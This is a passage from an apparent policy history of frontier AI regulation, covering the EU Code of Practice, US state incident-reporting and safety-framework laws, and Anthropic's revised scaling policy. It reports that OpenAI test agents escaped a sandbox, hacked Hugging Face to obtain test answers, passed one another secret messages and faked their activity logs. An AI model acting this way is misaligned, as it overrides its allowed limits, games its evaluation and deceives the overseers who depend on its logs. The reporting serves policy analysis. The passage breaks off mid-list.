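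The drafts partly support the complaint. The chairs dropped the common scale for risk tiers and the requirement that companies share their internal reports. But they kept compulsory outside testing, and they kept harmful manipulation as a risk that every signatory must assess, although the submission in the German register had asked them to remove both.

Other critics thought that the code gave too much weight to the extreme risks that AI safety researchers study. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), written for a company that hosts freely available models, objected that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency. The list of risks did become narrower. The first draft named six, including large-scale discrimination. The final code names four that every signatory must assess:

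- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Discrimination became one of many further risks to consider.

These four closely match the examples of dangerous capabilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and colleagues, and Anderljung was one of the vice-chairs. That supports the critics' view of where the priorities came from, but not necessarily their view of how the priorities got into the code. Anderljung's group dealt with governance, not the choice of risks, and by 2024 similar lists were common in government documents. The chairs said they had looked for risks that were specific to highly capable models, recognised in major international reports and possible for a developer to assess. Discrimination fits the first criterion poorly, because much simpler software can also discriminate.

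Three members of the European Parliament had also questioned the chairs' international expertise and the timing of their appointments, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*.

### Who signed

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms, and the safety chapter may never apply to them. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two leading Chinese developers, are not on the list.

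Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta is still bound by Article 55, but because it did not sign, it has to devise its own way of showing compliance and defend it to the AI Office.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and must prove by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules. This was a larger change for xAI than for most signatories, since it had recently reported commissioning no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It now accepted them as the default.

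### Enforcement from August 2026

The duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, the AI Office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" with them about their practices, according to the European Commission. In spring 2026, Anthropic briefed the Commission on the hacking abilities of its Mythos model, as the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* reports. Signing the code had put Anthropic in regular contact with the AI Office. Civil society had no similar regular contact. The Act's Advisory Forum, meant to give it a formal voice, still did not exist seven months after applications closed.

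On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, commission independent evaluations with access to a model's source code, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover (Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). It can also order a company to fix a problem or withdraw a model.

It had few people to do this. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. When the code was published, its chairs had called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit, and for higher pay and faster hiring like those of Britain's AI Security Institute. They had also assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the safety chapter, and warned that the Act's compute threshold would soon cover many more models. If more companies were covered, the same unit would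 have fewer staff for each.

In July 2026, just before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高's (2026) article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint does not by itself show that OpenAI broke the code, which allows up to five days to report a serious security breach.

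The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers, wrote in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Mätzler described the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thought the office now expected companies to be ready. The office also opened a whistleblower channel, which the chairs had recommended, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

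Companies send their full risk reports to the AI Office in confidence. If the Office persuades a company to tighten a risk tier or repeat an outside test, the public may learn of it only from a revised summary.

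## 2020 to 2026: incident reporting becomes law

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, unlike the risk reports that companies send to the AI Office, which describe what a model might do. In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed that companies share incident reports voluntarily through a neutral third party, and the AI Incident Database began to collect failures that the press had covered. By 2026, the EU and California required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to a public authority, and New York was due to follow in January 2027. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, but California officials concluded that their state's law did not cover the incident.

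### Choices in a reporting scheme

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compared reporting schemes in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. Some schemes help an industry learn from its mistakes and others help a government hold companies to account, but few do both, because people who expect a fine are reluctant to report themselves. India's guidelines for a national AI incident database avoid this conflict because reporting carries no threat of a penalty, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

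American aviation has a separate scheme for learning from safety problems. Pilots and other staff can report them in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and the aviation regulator usually cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA has received more than two million reports since 1975. The US rail regulator copied the scheme, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim thought AI developers might also be reluctant to join such a scheme, since they compete closely and already withhold technical information about their models.

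How much people can learn from a reporting scheme depends on how it defines an incident. Wei and Heim include near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, so a rule limited to major harm would have missed nearly all of them. But a rule that covers everything can overwhelm the people who read the reports, so compulsory schemes tend to cover only severe harm and leave near misses to voluntary schemes. International aviation rules are an exception because they require near misses to be investigated without assigning blame, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026).

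Companies may also exploit a gap in the definition. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and companies then did not report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

A short deadline lets a government respond sooner, but the company will know less when it writes the report. Wei and Heim suggested a brief first notice for severe incidents, which the company would complete after investigating. The scheme's designers must also decide who can read the reports. Other developers could learn from published reports, but attackers could too, and companies may write less candidly if they expect publication.

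### Proposals from CSET, CLTR and the OECD

In March 2024, CSET published *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, which proposed three reporting channels for the United States. Organisations would have to report certain incidents to an independent body, usually a government agency. They and others could report further incidents voluntarily, and journalists, watchdogs and the public would have a third channel. CSET argued that any one channel alone would leave gaps. Voluntary reporting in health care, for example, had missed incidents and produced data that researchers could not compare.

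CSET also wanted an independent agency to investigate the causes of major AI incidents, as safety boards do in transport. In January 2025, its paper *AI Incidents* listed what a compulsory report should contain, including the kind of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data and the people affected. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the CSET paper counted near misses as incidents and argued that reporting should be compulsory whatever the severity.

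The Centre for Long-Term Resilience made a more modest proposal to the British government. Shaffer Shane (2024), in *AI incident reporting*, counted more than 10,000 safety incidents that news outlets had recorded since 2014, and worried that ministers would learn of new kinds of harm from the news. The paper recommended three first steps:

- a system for the government to report failures in its own use of AI
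- a review by regulators and experts of the most worrying gaps
- staff in the technology ministry who could monitor and investigate incidents, possibly with a pilot database

None of these steps would have required AI companies to report anything, though the paper also recommended that the ministry learn about incidents in highly capable models. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary federal reporting hub, modelled on existing cybersecurity hubs.

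The OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, tried to settle the definition. In 2024 it defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. Under this definition, an event that nearly causes harm is not an incident.

### What the laws require

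The AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets exact deadlines for its signatories' reports under Article 55.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both kept Biden's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, define a "critical safety incident" the same way. Illinois has also adopted this definition.

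| | AI Act, Article 73 | Code of Practice, for Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Frontier developers | Frontier developers |
| To whom | National regulators | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust |
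| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; loss of control causing death or injury; some deception of the developer | The same as California |
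| Near misses | Not covered | Reach the AI Office only indirectly | Only through the deception clause | Only through the deception clause |
| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
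| Public access | Confidentiality rules apply | Confidentiality rules apply | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Exempt from public records law; anonymised annual summary from 2028 |

The Code defines near misses, but a company has to tell the AI Office about one only if the near miss seriously undermines the company's case that its model is acceptably safe. The company would then report it in an updated safety framework or model report, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* explains.

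The American laws define a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evade control.

SB 53's requirements took effect in January 2026. At the end of that month, only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). The official reporting form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025).

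New York's reporting period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened, or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. A large developer that fails to report one can be fined up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026).

### Older rules and AI research

The EU's deadlines come from medical device law. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, manufacturers have 2 days to report a serious public health threat, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act sets the same three deadlines, but its 2-day deadline covers disruption of critical infrastructure instead of public health threats. The two laws also share the term "serious incident" and much of its definition. Sharing so many arbitrary details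 is strong evidence of borrowing. The Commission's draft of April 2021 came a year after the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, but its reporting rules draw far more on medical device law than on anything AI researchers had written.

The medical rule also covers incidents that might have led to harm. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act included such incidents, but the final definition requires actual harm.

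That definition also resembles the OECD's, which lists similar harms in the same order. EU negotiators had agreed on their text before the OECD published its definition in 2024, so the OECD is more likely to have borrowed from the Act than the reverse. The same officials may also have worked on both.

The Code of Practice, drafted by researchers, kept the medical deadlines and added one for cybersecurity breaches, including theft of a model's weights and a model copying itself out of the company's control. Nothing in medical device law would have suggested covering self-copying, but ARC had tested GPT-4 for a related ability.

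SB 53 owes more to AI research. Its definition of an incident covers stolen weights, loss of control and models that deceive their developers, all of which had worried evaluators since at least 2023. It also has equivalents of CSET's three reporting channels. Frontier developers must report incidents, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to report those involving less powerful models, and members of the public can send in reports. The similarity is weak evidence of CSET's influence, because the US drug regulator's MedWatch system already took reports from manufacturers and others. California also left out the investigation agency CSET proposed and most of the information CSET wanted in a report.

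A more direct source for SB 53 is the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The legislature cited the group's work in SB 53, and a committee analysis described the bill as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations.

New York took its definition from California but kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours. EU law gives companies the same amount of time to report a breach of personal data, and New York's financial regulator has used that limit for cyber incidents since 2017. That regulator also publishes guidance for developers covered by the RAISE Act. The AI bill SB 1047 had a 72-hour deadline too, so the limit may have passed from data-breach rules to that bill and then to New York.

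### How California narrowed its definition

In July 2025, SB 53 still covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. It also covered loss of control that caused financial or property damage, and any deception a model used to get around its developer's controls, except in a test designed to provoke such deception (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)).

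By September, theft of weights and loss of control counted as incidents only if they caused death or bodily injury, and deception only if it demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that these and other changes were meant "to address opposition concerns". Anthropic supported the bill, while two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and three others opposed it unless legislators amended it.

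The changes removed most of the bill's requirements to report incidents before they caused harm. If someone stole the weights of a leading model, this part of the law would not require the developer to tell California unless somebody was hurt, and by then the state might have lost its best chance to prevent the harm.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the company had detected and stopped the attack itself. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test, apparently without a human telling them to.

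Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, tested these facts against the definition that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of its four categories require actual harm, and the break-in injured nobody and caused only limited financial loss. That left the deception clause, which has several conditions:

- **Deception to get around the developer's controls.** The agents had bypassed restrictions, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this from OpenAI.
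- **Outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.** OpenAI was testing hacking, but had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the incident arguably met this condition.
- **Materially increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest condition to meet, because a break-in with so little harm is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

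Jonathan Snow, deputy director for homeland security at California's emergency office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Pho (2026) described the hearing in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Later in August, METR reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 agents had found the message board, and 700 had joined the attack. The faked logs make the case for deception much stronger than it was when Snow spoke, but they do less to settle whether the incident demonstrated a greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer for the state could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents worked together to attack a company without their developer's knowledge. OpenAI's lawyers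 could answer that the agents were only trying to pass a test.

The state would have had a much easier case under the July 2025 version of SB 53. Deception would have counted as an incident without proof of catastrophic risk, and the harm to Hugging Face might have qualified as damage from loss of control.

The event does not fit the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident well, since nobody died and there is no public evidence of serious harm to property or infrastructure. The EU's Code of Practice fits better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks, that a model causes. OpenAI had signed the Code, but the AI Office could not yet impose fines.

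OpenAI had connected the attack to its own models by 21 July at the latest. Assuming each rule applied, a report counted from that date would have been due in New York on 24 July, at the AI Office on 26 July and in California on 5 August. OpenAI made its public statement before all three dates, but without a deadline, a company less willing to speak could have waited or said nothing.

### What lawmakers said afterwards

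A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is reasonable for an ordinary data leak, but this attack came from the AI models themselves, which is the kind of event the law's language on loss of control was meant to cover.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, blamed the veto of SB 1047 and said the earlier bill would have covered the break-in. He may be right, because SB 1047 would have required reports when a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, even if no one had been killed or injured. But the requirement applied only if the incident "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised much the same objection as under SB 53. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act,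 also called the veto a mistake. Newsom's office responded that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, said they did not regret doing so. Khanna preferred federal regulation.

Arnold and Llerena's main criticism was that a developer has to decide whether a model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has increased before it knows if it must report. Officials need the report to answer those questions. They suggested requiring reports of unexpected behaviour, advanced capabilities in dangerous fields, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was harmed. They also wanted agencies to have the power to investigate, because a date and a short summary would have left out much of what experts wanted to know, such as how hard it was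 for the agents to escape and whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents before.

Such a rule would produce many more reports, some of them trivial. That seems acceptable because each report is so short, but the emergency office would need staff who could tell which ones mattered.

Within days, Anthropic and Meta disclosed escapes similar to the break-in, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. In August, OpenAI asked California to go beyond reporting and require companies to monitor models during development (Fortune, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, concluded in November that California still needed to make sure the government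 received enough information about serious incidents.

It is hard to judge how many reports the existing duty has produced. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a confidential portal where developers and the public can file reports, but it does not give a count. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Cal OES must send the legislature and governor an annual summary starting in January 2027. The summary will cover only reported incidents, so a low number could mean that little went wrong, that most of what went wrong fell outside the law's definition, or that companies did not report it.

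## 2025 to 2026: states require safety frameworks as Anthropic drops its pause commitment

California's SB 53 requires incident reporting. It also requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, a kind of document that Anthropic first published voluntarily in 2023. The law took effect in January 2026. The following month, Anthropic rewrote its own framework and dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models.

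### The California report

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, in September 2024 and asked a group of experts to help design an alternative. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who co-directs Stanford's institute for human-centred AI; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. The final version of their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared on 17 June 2025. They endorsed no particular bill but recommended an approach they called "trust, but verify".

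Ziosi, Cuéllar and their co-authors explained in their 2026 report on carrying out SB 53 that regulating AI too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, which government bodies can check and use when they write later rules.

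Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill, SB 53, before the legislature. At that point it covered only whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would also require companies to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. The timing was good because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against stopping states from regulating AI.

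In his announcement, Wiener described the new requirements as codifying voluntary commitments that leading developers had already made, and he linked to the Seoul commitments. Those had taken their structure from responsible scaling policies, so the link is unusually direct evidence of where the law came from. The working group's contribution was partly political, because Newsom would have found it awkward to veto a bill based on advice from experts he had chosen.

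Three nonprofits sponsored the bill: Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action. In California, sponsors are outside groups that promote a bill and often help draft it.

In mid-July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added more of the working group's recommendations. Companies would have to include capability thresholds in their protocols, which brought the bill closer to an if-then commitment. They would also need a yearly outside audit of whether they followed their protocols, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

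### What legislators removed

SB 1047's opponents had campaigned publicly against its liability rules. SB 53 does not make developers liable for harm their models cause, and Wiener ended one message about the bill with "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The industry's complaints then shifted to paperwork, trade secrets and conflicting state laws. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reported that companies raised these complaints mostly in Wiener's office instead of in newspapers.

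Besides narrowing the definition of an incident, legislators made several other cuts by September, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed. They:

- removed the audits
- reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- raised the annual revenue at which the full duties apply from $100 million to $500 million
- took away the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers, and asked the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommendations instead
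- ended whistleblower protection for contractors
- let companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, instead of publishing their assessments

They also cut back what companies must disclose about outside testing. The July text would have required developers to publish how much access testers got before release and for how long, whether the testers were independent, and any limits on what they could tell the public or the government. The final law requires only a summary of the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The earlier version would have exposed the short testing periods and publication controls that outside testers had experienced at OpenAI.

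In *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) attributed the weakening of California's SB 53 to technology industry lobbying. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

### What a framework must contain

The duty applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each must describe how it approaches ten matters:

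1. using recognised standards and industry best practices
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
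6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs new disclosures
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry out these processes
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including from a model that gets around oversight

Thresholds, safeguards and a review before release are the main parts of an if-then commitment. But the law does not specify where the thresholds should be, which safeguards a dangerous model needs, or what a company must do if it lacks them, and it never requires a pause. Under the law, a company could write that it weighs risks against benefits case by case, then release a model that had crossed its highest threshold. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, because a signatory can go ahead only if it determines that the risks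 are acceptable.

The law's most demanding requirement is that companies "comply with" their own frameworks. A company that ignores its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, now risks a fine as well as embarrassment. But a $1 million fine would be small, at less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company with enough revenue to fall under this duty.

A company can also change its framework. It must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the text does not require it to publish before acting on the new version. In principle, a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and explain the change on 31 March. The public would at least learn that the company had lowered its standards, which a purely voluntary policy does not guarantee.

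### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it. In March 2026 she signed a new version that closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

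New York's negotiators also removed a requirement for outside audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes months of talks heavily influenced by industry. But according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the state created an office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. That office could make the law more demanding without a new vote, whereas California's legislature would have to pass any such change itself.

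Illinois kept the audit requirement in its law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the yearly independent audit as the law's main step beyond the other two. Under the May text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the auditor could see unredacted documents but could not have a financial interest in the developer or be paid according to the result. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

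| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025; rewritten March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Frameworks required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Contents | Ten subjects, with no set safeguards | Close to California's | The same ten subjects, in the May 2026 text |
| Independent audit | Cut from the bill | Removed in negotiations | Every year from 2028 |

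The Illinois audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so an auditor could accurately report full compliance with a weak one. The auditor would still catch a company that published a strong framework and ignored it, which outsiders would struggle to detect.

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compared the three laws and found a common core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It judged mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Disclosure has attracted wider support than licensing or liability, partly because people who distrust regulation can accept it as a limited measure while those who want stricter rules can treat it as a first step.

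GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three states coordinated their laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks and also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But much of this agreement comes from New York and Illinois reusing California's language, so their laws are better evidence of California's influence than of separate decisions to adopt what ARC Evals had proposed.

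### Anthropic's third policy

SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic released the third version of its responsible scaling policy. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea in 2023, led the rewrite. He had joined Anthropic full time in January 2025 to work on the policy. He gave his account of the changes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026).

Karnofsky thought Anthropic was trying to use the old policy's list of capabilities and required safeguards to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, assess the company's own risks, and push its staff to improve safeguards. The new policy separates these three purposes.

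The strict standards are now recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them if other companies do not. Karnofsky compared them to drug regulation, in which a company must make a convincing case that its product is safe but has some choice about how to do so. Governments could adopt the standards if they ever wanted rules strong enough to keep the risks low.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports, which cover all its models, including those that only its staff use. A report is supposed to describe the current level of risk. If Anthropic goes ahead with a high-risk model, the report must discuss how the company's models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what the company did to warn the public and encourage regulation. ARC Evals wanted similar disclosure from any developer using its exception for competitors, but Anthropic no longer promises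 to pause, so it needs no exception.

To motivate its staff, Anthropic publishes a Roadmap of goals for better safeguards. It can change the goals, and it has dropped the idea of delaying a model until the goals are met. Karnofsky expected the prospect of embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to be enough incentive, though he called this an open question.

External review of the Risk Reports is required only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky conceded that the threshold should ideally be lower, and said that a review of the first report had already begun. He thought impartial reviewers would be hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. A reviewer would also see sensitive information, and Anthropic would struggle to dispute an unfair verdict publicly without revealing that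 information.

### Karnofsky's verdict on the idea

According to Karnofsky, the original RSPs were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulation could later require, and build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky's best example of success was resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. To meet its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to stop its models from helping amateurs make chemical and biological weapons. Largely because of pressure from the policy, its researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that detect and block such requests. Other staff had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and cheap, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and make sure that partners selling the models used them too. Karnofsky believed that so many busy teams would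 not have cooperated without a public commitment, but he was unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

A commenter on the post doubted that it was, giving a rough estimate that about 10 hours' work could jailbreak almost any model, which would barely delay someone seriously trying to build a biological weapon. The commenter admitted spending only about five hours on the question, so this is weak evidence against the safeguards, but Karnofsky's essay gives no measurements in their favour either.

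The higher safety levels worked much less well. Staff generally understood them to require protecting models from theft by state-backed hackers once the models reached the next thresholds for weapons or AI research. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching those thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the security could plausibly be ready by then only if Anthropic paused development, perhaps for years, or restricted its models so much that the effect would be similar. He cited RAND's finding that the highest level of security was not yet possible.

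Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky wrote that he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. He has an interest in saying so, as a senior employee married to the company's president, but his admission of pressure is more credible because it reflects badly on Anthropic. Any if-then commitment that a company judges for itself has the same weakness, because the more the promised response would hurt the company, the stronger the temptation to decide that the condition has not been met.

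Karnofsky also thought that he and METR had expected too much of capability tests. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused during such a long period of uncertainty might not persuade any others to stop.

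Karnofsky concluded that governments can require practices AI companies already follow much more easily than practices none of them follows. SB 53 fits this well. Several companies already had frameworks, so California could make them compulsory, but no company had paused under one. Karnofsky hoped that companies would adopt more safeguards that didn't slow them down, and that laws would then require those too. This could steadily raise standards, but it gives companies considerable influence over what the law will require.

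### Broken promises and lost effort

The commenter who doubted the jailbreak safeguards also accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Employees had told the commenter more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company, and some had dismissed the suggestion that Anthropic would change the policy when the time came. Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for giving people that impression. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions, and that Anthropic had specifically warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That defence is technically sound but does not address what employees told outsiders.

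The same critic's larger objection was that if-then commitments had drawn people and money away from efforts to slow AI down. The critic believed that around 60% of the AI safety field's talent and funding had gone into such plans, including at evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research. The critic argued that those people could instead have been explaining the danger directly to politicians and campaigning for measures with an immediate effect, such as legal liability for harm or a halt to building data centres.

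Karnofsky replied that work on evaluations had begun before if-then commitments, had attracted more resources, and was useful without them. He agreed that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes, but thought this was even worse news for people who wanted to slow it immediately. He also argued that a global pause in 2023 would have sacrificed years of useful safety research while preventing almost no catastrophic risk. The critic answered that this missed the point, because the aim had been to slow AI gradually and make later pauses easier.

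California's two bills give each side some support. SB 1047 included liability and passed both chambers, so legislators were more open to direct regulation than Karnofsky's reply suggests. But Newsom vetoed it and signed the bill that relied on companies' own frameworks. No one can know whether a larger campaign would have changed that decision.

Karnofsky also answered the argument that Anthropic should pause alone to warn governments. He thought this would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He did not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but said he could not define in advance when one would be wise. This is a serious argument against a fixed rule, but without such a rule outsiders have no stated condition under which Anthropic would stop, which was the main thing the 2023 policy had offered them.

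California may yet impose such conditions itself. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) noted in mid-November 2026 that state law set no safety standard for frontier models to meet before release. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that on 18 November Newsom proposed baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight, a state power to shut down AI in an emergency, and a cap on AI systems' ability to improve themselves. The shutdown power and the cap go well beyond what companies already do, so by Karnofsky's reasoning they will be the hardest parts to pass.

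## 2026: governments and outside evaluators gain access to unreleased models

In the months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, some outsiders gained earlier access to what AI companies were building. In June 2026, President Trump ordered agencies to create a scheme to examine powerful models before release. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators work inside their offices. Both kinds of access were officially voluntary, though critics soon doubted that a company could refuse the government.

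### What Executive Order 14409 set up

Trump signed the order on 2 June. Its text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to design a process with four steps:

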